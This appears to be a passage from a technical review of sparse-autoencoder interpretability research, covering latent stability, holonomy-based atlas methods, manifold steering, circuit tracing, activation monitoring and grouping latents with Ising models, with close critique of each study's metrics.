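To test whether the stable latents came from the training procedure rather than from GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The agreement between runs therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and a high-scoring description isn't enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

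### Do the unstable latents share a subspace?

When a latent appears in one run but not in others, it may capture something that the other runs did not, or the other runs may describe the same part of the space with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that the main axes of the unstable decoder directions in one run accounted well for the unstable directions in other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run also worked almost as well on another.

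However, the subspace that unstable latents share is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions fill, was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59–65%), compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a typical vector in this space. Individual concepts have far smaller subspaces, such as the weekday plane or the six dimensions of the character-count curve. The result shows that unstable latents are concentrated in a certain part of the space, but not that they divide into small groups with one concept each.

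Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions had no special arrangement, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was a sum of eight directions. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

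Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that 25%. If each run had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost every latent would be within 45° of one in any other run and count as a match. Many of the latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can make latents unstable and don't claim it accounts for every unstable latent.

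### Agreement on particular manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues looked for agreement on concepts they had already identified. They compared different types of autoencoder trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two sets when one item can be split among several partners. The decoder directions agreed only weakly. The latents' activity on random text agreed slightly more, but not clearly. On activations from a single manifold, the agreement was strong. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders share the geometry of the concepts rather than the individual latents. We would expect this if different runs produce different axes or tiles for the same surface.

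Some of this agreement is inevitable because, as they note, an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two accurate codes for the weekday circle must both keep Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, however they divide up the circle. Agreement on a manifold therefore confirms that both codes contain the position, but it gives little evidence of whether the model treats the manifold as a unit. The comparison also covers different architectures rather than different seeds of the same one.

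### Agreement between different models

Two language models have separate activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their decoder directions by angle. They can instead give both models the same text and match latents that activate at the same points in it. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* and found that the matched decoder directions were arranged similarly across models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite later work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures.

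Similar arrangements make it less likely that the latents are peculiar to one model, but the similarity could have a simpler explanation than a shared set of units. Both models were trained on text, and the statistics of text are enough to arrange the months in a circle. Each model's latent for Monday would activate on the same words even if the models represented weekdays differently. And if both models represented weekdays as a circle, their autoencoders could still learn different axes for it.

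Training a single autoencoder on several models at once also guarantees agreement. Thasarathan and colleagues did this with vision models, and Li points out that the shared code aligned the models' concepts by construction. This shows that one description can serve several models, but not that separately trained autoencoders would have found it.

### Stability from a constraint

Archetypal autoencoders raise the same issue for a single model. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each decoder direction to lie in the convex hull of the training activations, which means it must be a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from the hull.

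Ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts recur and half are new. The average would be the same if every direction were 60° from its match, but Paulo and Belrose did find separate groups of high and low similarity in Pythia. Archetypal autoencoders were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as standard autoencoders.

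The constraint doesn't solve the problem of the circle, though. The convex hull of a circle is the disk inside it, and the hull of seven evenly spaced days is a heptagon. Both contain points in every direction from the centre, so the constraint allows any set of axes. If two archetypal autoencoders learned the same axes, something else must have made them agree. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialization and to the metric used to measure stability.

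If the activations are not centred first, two dictionaries could choose quite different points on the circle and still appear to agree under this metric. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre is 2 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane. The vectors from the origin to two points a quarter-turn apart then have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Fel and colleagues tested whether dictionaries recover directions that a classifier uses and whether they separate artificial mixtures of concepts. Neither test depends on stability, and they report that relaxed archetypal autoencoders gave more structured results throughout. This supports the method for vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get archetypal autoencoders to reconstruct activations competitively on text.

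Gerasimov and colleagues tried a different way to make a dictionary stable. They pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. This is more informative than the dictionary's initial stability, which the selection guarantees. However, some latents became less reproducible during the training, which suggests that less stable directions also help to reconstruct activations.

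A GPT-2 with random weights would also be a useful control for archetypal autoencoders. If separately trained ones agreed just as well on that model, their stability would come from the constraint or the starting point rather than from anything a trained model had learned.

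## Whether local descriptions join consistently

Separately trained autoencoders may describe the same subspace with different axes, and so may different regions of a single activation space. These descriptions are still consistent if fixed rules convert one into another and the rules agree with each other. For example, converting euros to dollars, dollars to yen, and yen back to euros at consistent rates and without fees returns the original amount. Javidnia applied a similar check to language models by carrying vectors around loops of clusters. The mixtures of factor analyzers in earlier experiments have no rules for converting between regions, so they can't be checked this way as they stand.

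### How the atlas works

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, published in March, Javidnia mainly studied layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where each activation has 3,072 numbers. The method has six steps:

1. Collect about 200,000 activations from encyclopedia articles, web pages and code, and sort them into 128 clusters with k-means. Treat each cluster as a chart, and link it to the charts with the nearest centres.
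2. Give each chart 32 perpendicular axes, the directions in which its activations vary most.
3. For each linked pair of charts, u and v, find the activations whose two nearest centres are those of u and v. These are the overlap.
4. Estimate the transport, which is the rule for converting u's coordinates into v's. A regression on the overlap gives a matrix that predicts each activation's v coordinates from its u coordinates. Keep the part of the matrix that rotates or reflects, called Q, and drop the part that stretches.
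5. Build a second conversion rule from the axes alone. The dot products between v's axes and u's axes form another matrix, and its rotating or reflecting part is the correspondence proxy, P.
6. Combine the two rules into an edge defect, g = PᵀQ, and multiply the defects around a closed loop of charts to get a matrix h.

Since Pᵀ reverses P, the edge defect takes a vector from u to v with the fitted rule and brings it back with the proxy. If the two rules agree, g is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. Two scores measure the disagreement:

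shearing = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

holonomy = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

Here k is the number of axes per chart, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because ‖Q − P‖ equals ‖g − I‖, shearing measures the mismatch on a single link. Holonomy measures the mismatch accumulated around a whole loop.

Choosing different axes can remove some of the mismatch. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the charts without forming a loop. Starting from one chart and moving outward along the tree, we can redefine each new chart's axes so that the defect on the link leading to it becomes the identity. Javidnia proves that the defect on each remaining link then equals the holonomy of the loop it closes. In Llama, the largest connected group had 90 charts and 173 links. The tree used 89 links, leaving 84 loops to check.

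The computed values matched this theorem to within rounding error. This shows that the code does the algebra correctly, but it isn't evidence about Llama, because the theorem holds for any set of rotations, including random ones.

### What the scores measure

Javidnia repeated the analysis on two other models. As a control, he also replaced the axes in Llama's charts with random ones while keeping the same clusters and links:

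| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama, random axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 84 | 61 | 80 | 84 |
| Median shearing | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Mean holonomy | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.546 | 1.002 |
| Highest holonomy | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.790 | 1.045 |
| Mean holonomy as a turn of every vector | 46° | 58° | 45° | 90° |

Javidnia says the holonomy score ranges from 0 to 1, but the control scores above 1. In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ scores √(1 − cos θ), so a half-turn scores the maximum of √2, or about 1.41. The maximum is also √2 in 32 dimensions, for a matrix that reverses every vector. A random rotation in 32 dimensions scores about 1, which explains the control's average.

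The control shows that the fitted axes of linked charts are related, which is unsurprising because neighbouring clusters are likely to vary in similar ways. It would be more informative to give every chart the same 32 axes. Q and P would then both be the identity, and every score would be zero in any model. Shared axes therefore always remove the holonomy, but they describe each region less accurately. To choose between a global and a local description, we need to know how much accuracy is lost, and the loop scores don't measure that.

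The scores are fairly reproducible. Repeating the later steps with five random seeds gave mean holonomies between 0.545 and 0.558 in Llama, and using 64 or 256 clusters instead of 128 changed the mean little. When Javidnia resampled the overlaps in one loop, that loop's score typically varied by about 0.03. But the mean depended on the layer, ranging from 0.430 at layer 12 to 0.668 at layer 4.

Small mismatches can also add up to a large holonomy. If the mismatches on successive links are unrelated, a loop of L links with shearing s on each has a score of roughly

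√(1 − (1 − 2s²)ᴸ)

If s is 0.20, five links give 0.58, slightly above Llama's average. Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of these mismatches, because the scores were stable under resampling. But the two conversion rules can disagree systematically even in a flat space.

For example, suppose all activations lie in a flat plane and each chart keeps only one axis. The axis of u points east, and the axis of v points 60° north of east. Their dot product is 0.5, so the proxy converts +1 into +1. If the activations in the overlap vary mainly along a line 120° counterclockwise from east, the u coordinate falls as the v coordinate rises, and the fitted rule converts +1 into −1. Shearing reaches its maximum of 1, although two ordinary coordinates describe the whole plane.

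The formula for the edge defect g has a more basic problem. Q maps u's coordinates to v's and Pᵀ maps back, so g starts and ends in u's coordinates, while the next defect in the loop starts and ends in v's. Multiplying the two defects treats u's and v's axes as if they were the same.

The result can then depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. The direction of greatest variation in a cluster is a line, and nothing in the data determines which end is positive. Suppose three charts with two axes each form a loop, and their edge defects turn vectors by 10°, 10° and −20°. The product is the identity, so holonomy is zero. Reversing one axis in the chart where the last defect starts changes that defect from −20° to 20° and raises holonomy to 0.48, although the activations are the same.

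Javidnia's argument that holonomy doesn't depend on the choice of axes assumes that each defect maps u's coordinates to v's. This is true of Q but not of PᵀQ, so if the code follows the published formula, some of the reported holonomy may come from the choice of axes. Multiplying the Q matrices around each loop instead would avoid this.

### A sphere with holonomy and global coordinates

Even a correct measurement of holonomy would not rule out global coordinates, as the arrow carried around the globe showed earlier. Writing that trip in coordinates shows where the turn comes from. Take a sphere of radius 1 and give each point a chart with two axes that lie flat against the surface. Use the proxy P as the transport, so that each step projects the arrow onto the next chart's plane and restores its length. In small steps around one octant, which is an eighth of the sphere's surface, the arrow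 changes as follows:

- At the North Pole, (0, 0, 1), the arrow points along (1, 0, 0).
- On the equator at (1, 0, 0), it points south, along (0, 0, −1).
- A quarter of the way around the equator, at (0, 1, 0), it still points south.
- Back at the North Pole, it points along (0, 1, 0).

With k = 2, this turn gives the loop a holonomy of exactly 1, but the same three coordinates describe every arrow in the list and every position.

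The turn occurs because each chart keeps only two of the three dimensions. If Bᵤ is the matrix whose columns are u's axes, and each chart keeps all three dimensions, the conversion from u to v is BᵥᵀBᵤ. For a loop through u, v and w, the conversions multiply to

(BᵤᵀB_w)(B_wᵀBᵥ)(BᵥᵀBᵤ) = I

because each B times its own transpose is the identity. The same would be true in Llama if each chart kept all 3,072 dimensions instead of 32. Holonomy under this transport therefore always depends on what the charts leave out.

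Holonomy doesn't imply that a surface needs more than one chart. A single flat map centred on the North Pole covers the whole octant, even though carrying an arrow around the octant's edge turns it by 90°. Conversely, the weekday circle needs two charts but has no holonomy, because an arrow pointing forward along the circle still points forward after a full lap.

Charts that are too far apart can create holonomy on the circle, though. With three evenly spaced charts, the forward directions of neighboring charts are 120° apart and have a dot product of −0.5. The proxy therefore reverses the arrow at each step, and after three steps the arrow returns to its starting chart pointing backwards. With seven charts, neighboring forward directions are 51° apart, so the proxy doesn't reverse the arrow and the effect disappears.

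Javidnia's score could also miss the curvature of the sphere, because it compares two transport rules with each other. If the charts are close together, a transport fitted to how activations vary in the overlap should nearly match the proxy. The edge defects would then be close to the identity, and so the score would be close to zero, even though either rule alone turns the arrow by 90°.

No choice of axes within the charts can remove holonomy, so it still matters to someone who wants a direction along a curved surface to keep the same meaning everywhere. Javidnia acknowledges that the results depend on the chosen proxy and fitted transports, and that they prove nothing about the topology of an underlying continuous structure. These limits are hard to reconcile with his broader claim that the scores measure when and why "global interpretability breaks".

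### Semantic sections

In the follow-up, *Semantic Sections*, a feature is a family of vectors, one per chart, related by transport. To find these families, or sections, Javidnia starts with one axis of one chart and carries it to linked charts. Where several routes reach the same chart, the method averages the vectors that arrive. It then removes charts where the mismatch is too large, and sorts what is left into three classes:

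- A tree-local section covers charts that form no loop, so nothing tests whether the vector would return unchanged.
- A globalizable section contains at least one loop, and the vector comes back nearly unchanged.
- A twisted section has only small mismatches between linked charts, but the vector changes noticeably around a loop.

Everything else counts as fragile. Javidnia started from 512 axes in each model and merged sections that were nearly the same:

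| Model | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

About 70% of the sections were fragile. Among those with loops, 16 were globalizable and 7 were twisted, which counts against the view that descriptions usually fail to join.

The boundary between globalizable and twisted is also a matter of degree. The mismatch around a loop is the distance between the original vector and the vector after it is carried around the loop, both scaled to length 1. Javidnia sets the boundary at an average mismatch of 0.35, which is a turn of about 20°. The four twisted sections he describes in detail average 0.37 to 0.40, or about 21° to 23°. Llama's twisted section has four charts and an average mismatch of about 7° on each link, so the mismatches on four links could add up to as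 much as 28°. Its 22° turn could therefore come from small errors on each link.

The distance ignores sign, so a vector that comes back reversed counts as unchanged. For a temperature direction, "hotter" could come back as "colder" and the section would still be globalizable. Sign matters in a sparse autoencoder, because each latent can move the reconstruction in only one direction.

Javidnia's main evidence for sections is a test of whether they can be used to identify the same feature in different charts. Gemma's 14 globalizable sections contain 1,221 pairs of charts. The cosine similarity between the vectors in a pair exceeds 0.3 for 19.57% of pairs, 0.5 for 2.62%, and 0.7 for none. Matching by section identifies all 1,221 pairs as matches, and Javidnia concludes that features are better described as sections than as single vectors.

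However, the section method's perfect score follows from the definition of a true match. A pair counts as a true match if both vectors belong to the same section, and the method predicts a match under the same condition, so it would score 100% even if the sections had been assembled at random. According to one table caption, the sections recover all pairs "by construction", but the paper still presents the comparison as its most important result.

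The low cosine similarities could mean that cosine similarity misses real matches, or that transport links largely unrelated vectors. Telling which is true would require separate evidence of whether two vectors represent the same concept. Javidnia describes the example sections by their chart numbers and geometric scores, not by the texts in them, and each section starts from an axis of variation that may have no clear meaning.

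The first explanation is plausible. On the weekday circle, the directions for "later in the week" at Monday and at Wednesday have a cosine similarity of −0.22, although they mean the same thing relative to each day. A section, which assigns a direction to each point on the circle, could connect them. But the two axes of the weekday plane also describe every day and every such direction, so the example doesn't rule out global coordinates.

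The second explanation is also possible, because the transport discards any stretching or shrinking. If two charts' axes are almost perpendicular, converting a vector directly from one chart to the other may preserve only a fifth of its length. The transport restores the full length, which hides how little the original and converted vectors have in common.

The meaning of the cosine similarities also depends on whether Javidnia computed them from chart coordinates or full activations. By definition, a section stores each vector as 32 chart coordinates. If he compared these lists directly, the similarities would mean little, because each chart has its own axes. Two random lists of 32 numbers have an average absolute similarity of about 0.14, and the example sections in Gemma average 0.16 to 0.23. If he first converted the vectors back to full activations, an average of 0.2 would be far above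 chance.

### Other measurements around loops

Javidnia's robustness checks all use the same basic method, and the second paper reuses the atlases from the first. Two other groups of experiments measure holonomy in different ways, so neither is a replication.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, studied small image classifiers using loops of inputs instead of clusters. They constructed a circle of 12 slightly altered images around each test image and found the rotation that best aligned the activations near each image with those near the next. They then multiplied the rotations around the circle. They divided their score by 2√p, where p is the number of dimensions, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

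The reported values are tiny, averaging between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for circles of radius 0.1. In a separate network, a loop of radius zero, which repeats the same image, gave a value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. This was higher than the value for any loop of nonzero radius in that test, where radii went up to 0.02.

The published formula may explain why Sevetlidis and Pavlidis got values near 10⁻⁷, which is about the size of rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic. To reduce noise, they use the same nearby activations, measured from the same centre, for both ends of each step. The rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is no rotation, so the formula should give zero for every network. When they chose separate neighbours for the two ends, the score rose by 0.22 in one case, which they attribute to noise. Unless the code differs from the formula, these results are weak evidence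 about the networks' geometry.

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B using the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, with the model's next layer determining the transport. At each of 390 activations, Richards compared the plane spanned by the directions of two strongly active latents with the plane spanned by those of one active and one inactive latent.

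Richards drew a small circle in each plane and, at each point on the circle, calculated how the next layer transforms small changes along the two directions. Matching these transformations from one point to the next carries the pair of directions around the circle. The holonomy is the angle by which the pair turns, divided by the area inside the circle. In a check on a few planes, the angle grew with the square of the radius, as we would expect if it came from curvature.

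Before looking at the data, Richards predicted that planes of active latents would have more holonomy, but they had about 26% less (95% confidence interval 14% to 36%). Richards leaves the cause open, though one possible reason is that the next layer responds more evenly to directions the model is currently using. However, to make the planes comparable, Richards had to centre the circles on constructed points, typically more than ten radii from the real activations. Differences in how much the transport distorted the two directions, including by stretching, accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap.

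The loops in this experiment lie in flat planes, where two coordinates are enough to identify every point. The holonomy comes from changes in the next layer's response, so it is evidence about whether a latent has the same effect at different points, not about whether activations have global coordinates.

### What a decisive loop test would need

The method would first have to give the right answer on artificial activations with a known structure. One dataset could contain sums of fixed directions, another sums of points on circles and spheres in fixed subspaces, and a third separate axes in each region with a planted twist around some loops. If the first dataset also produced a mean holonomy of about 0.55, Llama's score would not be evidence against a single dictionary.

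Changing the axes at random within each chart should leave the loop scores the same. *Categorical Trace Loop Networks for Gauge-Randomized Holonomy Regression* (Maruyama, 2026) uses synthetic data in which each point on a grid has randomly rotated axes. Rotating the axes changes the conversions between neighbouring points but not suitable measurements around a loop. Testing whether the scores stay the same under random changes of axes would show whether the problem with Javidnia's edge defect affects the published scores.

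The charts should come from the autoencoder's latents if the test is to tell us about sparse autoencoders. For a concept such as the months, each chart could use the latents active along one stretch of the curve. Latents active in two neighbouring charts need no conversion, so the test would concern the latents that drop out and the ones that replace them. Researchers could follow the calendar from January to December and back to January. They could also keep the month fixed and change the context, for example from diaries to news reports to song lyrics and back to diaries.

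The result should not depend on one transport rule. Researchers could compare a rule based on the axes, a rule fitted to the overlaps, and one based on the model's next layer, as Richards did. Going from one chart to another and straight back encloses no area, so any change in the vector comes from the method. Loops that enclose an area would need to change the vector clearly more than these round trips do.

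They would also need to measure how well one shared subspace describes the concept in all the charts. Together with the loop score, this would separate cases that holonomy alone can't:

| | The vector returns unchanged | The vector returns changed |
|---|---|---|
| One small subspace fits every chart | One set of axes is enough, as for the weekday circle | The surface is curved but has global ambient coordinates, as for the sphere |
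| Each chart needs its own subspace | The local descriptions differ but join consistently | This is the best evidence that only local descriptions are available |

Finally, the test should check whether the differences affect the model's behaviour. Suppose that adding a vector to activations from diaries makes the model move an appointment from Monday to Tuesday. Researchers could carry the vector to song lyrics by two routes and test both resulting vectors there, along with the original and a random vector of the same length. If the carried vectors changed the day more reliably than the original, the conversion rules would be useful. If the two routes also produced vectors with different effects, the holonomy would matter for the model's behaviour. But if the original vector worked just as well in the lyrics, a single direction would be enough for this purpose, however high the holonomy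 score was.

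## What follows for treating features as basic units

Researchers label latents, steer models with them, trace computations through them and monitor them for problems. A label only has to describe when a latent is active, whereas steering also requires the latent's decoder direction to have the same effect when added to many different activations. A latent that covers one stretch of a concept with a curved representation may therefore be a good unit for labeling but not for steering.

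### Labelling

Researchers or a language model label a latent after looking at the texts on which it is active. Researchers can then check whether the label predicts the latent's activity on new text. The latent that Goodfire found for cold weather could pass this check perfectly, but someone reading a list of 32,768 labels still would not learn that cold weather and extreme heat are two ends of one scale, with mild weather between them.

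Goodfire accepts that such labels can be accurate locally, although the global structure is missing. For example, "cold weather" correctly describes one end of the scale, and it is all that someone needs to find texts about blizzards. Bhalla and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that anyone who inspects directions in isolation will find no meaning or a false one.

The missing scale matters more when researchers treat the list of labels as an inventory of what the model represents. If an autoencoder divides the years among 30 latents, the inventory has 30 entries where the model may have a single curve. A larger dictionary could produce 60 entries for the same model.

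### Steering with a fixed vector

To steer a model, researchers usually add a fixed vector to its activations. On the weekday circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and its effect depends on where it starts:

- Added to Monday, it gives Tuesday exactly.
- Added to Wednesday, it gives (−0.60, 1.76), which still points closer to Wednesday than to any other day but lies 1.86 from the centre of a circle of radius 1.
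- Added to Friday, it gives (−1.28, 0.35), which points closest to Thursday.

Rotating the plane that contains the days of the week by about 51° moves each day to the next, which adding a single fixed vector cannot do. The rotation needs only the plane's two fixed axes, so the example counts against single directions as units for steering, but not against global coordinates.

Similarly, adding a Wednesday latent's direction to a Monday activation at strength 1 gives a point in the direction of Tuesday. Wednesday becomes the nearest day only when the strength exceeds 2.25, and by then the activation is 2.25 times as far from the centre as any real day. If each day has its own latent, switching Monday's off and Wednesday's on moves the activation exactly to Wednesday, but this requires knowing that the two latents belong together.

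Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this curvature explains why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle. The usual evidence for the brittleness is AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which autoencoders did worse than several simple baselines. One baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it and steers by adding the resulting fixed vector. Since this method also steers along a single direction, curvature alone can't explain why the autoencoders did worse.

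Choosing the wrong latents seems to be a large part of the explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name latents, autoencoders performed nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. Tiling could still contribute, because when many latents cover one concept, it is easier to pick one whose coverage doesn't match the concept being tested.

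### Steering along a curve

To test curvature directly, researchers need concepts whose shape they already know. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations of all questions with the same answer, then fitted one smooth curve through the averages and another to the model's output probabilities.

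They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some lines, unrelated words had a higher combined probability than any single answer.

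An ideal weekday circle would give much the same result. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where the activation contains little information about the day.

But the two routes end at the same point, so someone who only wants to replace Tuesday with Friday can use the straight line at full strength. The curve matters when stopping partway and, as the earlier example shows, when reusing a vector from a different starting point. Wurgaft and colleagues did not steer with autoencoder latents, so their experiment tests straight-line steering in general.

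They also measured how closely distances between answers in activation space correlate with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The length of a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring answers. If both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order in roughly equal steps, the third and tenth letters are about seven steps apart on each. That would be true even if every letter had a random activation.

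The interventions are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran them in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, and these activations traced a path that bent like the activation curve. But layer 28 is close to the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that weekday predictions change smoothly there but abruptly in earlier layers.

*Single Token Geometry 04*, from the newsletter deepmanifold, welcomes the study's challenge to straight-line steering but objects that the study doesn't define "manifold" precisely enough. The objection has some merit, because a spline through seven averages is a smooth curve whether or not the model represents anything between them.

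According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering in a straight line works when the concept lies on a straight line. It may be hard to know in advance whether it does. Bhalla and colleagues list age as a line in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a curve for ages in layer 28 of the same model. The two studies also used different prompts, so a concept's shape may depend on the layer, the prompts, or both.

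Steering along a curve also requires labelled examples of the concept's values. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the surface from activations without labels. It scores a path with an energy that sums how far the model's outputs stray from the output curve. This step still needs labels, because the output curve passes through the average output for each known answer.

### Tracing circuits

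A circuit is the chain of steps by which a model turns an input into an output. Researchers can trace one by drawing a graph whose nodes are active latents and whose links show how strongly one latent influences another. If several latents each cover part of a concept, a single operation on that concept may appear as several links.

Suppose a model added two days by rotating the weekday plane by 103°. (Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B appears to do this arithmetic with ordinary numbers instead.) With one latent per day, the graph for a question about Monday would link Monday to Wednesday, and the graph for a question about Tuesday would link Tuesday to Thursday. Someone who traced all seven questions would see seven links that look like memorised facts, although the model applied one rule.

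The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real example. Ten latents cover the character count. If ten more covered the line width, it could take up to 100 links between the two sets to describe what Gurnee and colleagues identified as a rotation. The latents were still useful for finding the mechanism.

A graph with many parallel links may describe the model correctly, even if a single rule would be simpler. The model could store seven separate facts instead of using a rotation, and the graph should then have seven links. Researchers can test this by setting the activation to a point between Monday and Tuesday. A rotation would move it to a point between Wednesday and Thursday, while separate facts would probably give one day or the other.

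### Monitoring

A monitor checks a model's activations for a concept and raises an alarm when the concept appears. If the concept is tiled, a monitor that uses one latent covers only one tile. For example, if each day of the week has its own latent, the monitor would miss six days out of seven. Its developers might not notice if they chose the latent and tested it on examples from the same part of the concept.

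They could watch all seven latents instead, but false alarms would add up. If each latent is wrongly active on 0.1% of tokens, the group could raise false alarms on up to 0.7%. They could also measure the length of the activation's component in the weekday plane, which is 1 for every day of the week.

A single direction can also be enough to detect all seven weekdays, depending on where their circle lies. If the circle is centred on where the activation would be with no weekday mentioned, a direction in its plane is positive for at most four of the days. But if every weekday also shifts the activation out of the plane by the same amount, the direction of that shift detects all seven. GPT-2's weekday shape resembles a cone, with a separate axis for intensity, so it may have such a direction.

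A single direction can therefore represent whether a concept is present, even when representing its value takes two or more. Detecting presence is often enough for a monitor. But this reasoning uses an idealised circle, so we can't infer from it how often real monitors miss parts of a concept.

### Recovering groups from activity

Many of these problems would be easier to handle if researchers knew which latents belonged to the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups by recording only whether each latent is active, and fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern s is proportional to

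exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. Jᵢⱼ is the coupling that Bhalla and colleagues also use to tell compact capture from tiling, positive for latents that tend to be active together and negative for latents that exclude each other. With only two latents, it is

J = ¼ log(P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only the first) × P(only the second)))

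For example, here are three pairs of latents, each active on 10% of tokens:

| Both active | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | 88% | 1.29 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 80.1% | −0.63 |

In the first row, the latents are independent. We would expect the second row if two axes described the same concept together, and the third row if two latents covered different parts of it.

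Including the other latents helps remove indirect links. Latents for rain and wind may often be active together because both topics appear in weather forecasts. If a third latent, which represents forecasts, fully accounts for this, the coupling between the rain and wind latents is zero even though they are correlated.

To find groups, Bhalla and colleagues look for sets of latents that are strongly coupled to one another, ignoring the signs of the couplings. A group can therefore contain latents that exclude each other as well as latents that activate together. Finally, they test whether each group's activity varies mainly along a few dimensions.

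They argue that the similarity of decoder directions is a poor guide to such groups. Two perpendicular axes of the weekday plane have a similarity of 0, although both are needed to represent every day. If each day has its own latent, the latents for Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. However, Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 by grouping latents with similar directions. The latents for neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, so a chain of neighbours can connect the whole circle.

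Bhalla and colleagues tested how well five measures separate concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, using the top three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Two measures separated the concepts most clearly: Ising couplings and the simpler probability that one latent is active given that another is. Decoder similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them.

This comparison is small. Nine latents form 36 pairs, and in only nine of those do both latents belong to the same concept. The simpler measure did as well as the Ising model, so the test gives no reason to prefer the Ising model. The test may also have been biased against decoder similarity. If Bhalla and colleagues chose the latents with the same step-by-step procedure as in their reconstruction test, each choice removed the variance along the chosen direction, which favours latents that point in different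 directions.

The researchers also applied the method without labels to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents uncertainty in scientific texts, such as the degree of measurement error. These examples are promising, but they don't show how often the method succeeds.

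Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable" and describe it as a workaround. Latents that respond to several unrelated things make the couplings less distinct. The method also works best when the couplings within a group are mostly positive or mostly negative, but the dilution they found in trained autoencoders produces a mix of both.

It also takes a lot of text to distinguish latents that exclude each other from latents that are merely rare. In the autoencoder studied, an average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens, so two unrelated latents would both be active on only about four tokens in a million.

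Once researchers have a group of latents, they can use its decoder directions without relying on the latents' values. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting activations onto the space spanned by three decoder directions recovered the concept's shape better than the values of the three latents did. On an ideal circle, the latents for Monday and Tuesday are inactive from Wednesday to Sunday, but their decoder directions span the whole weekday plane, so projecting any day's activation onto that plane gives its position.

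### Autoencoders with multidimensional units

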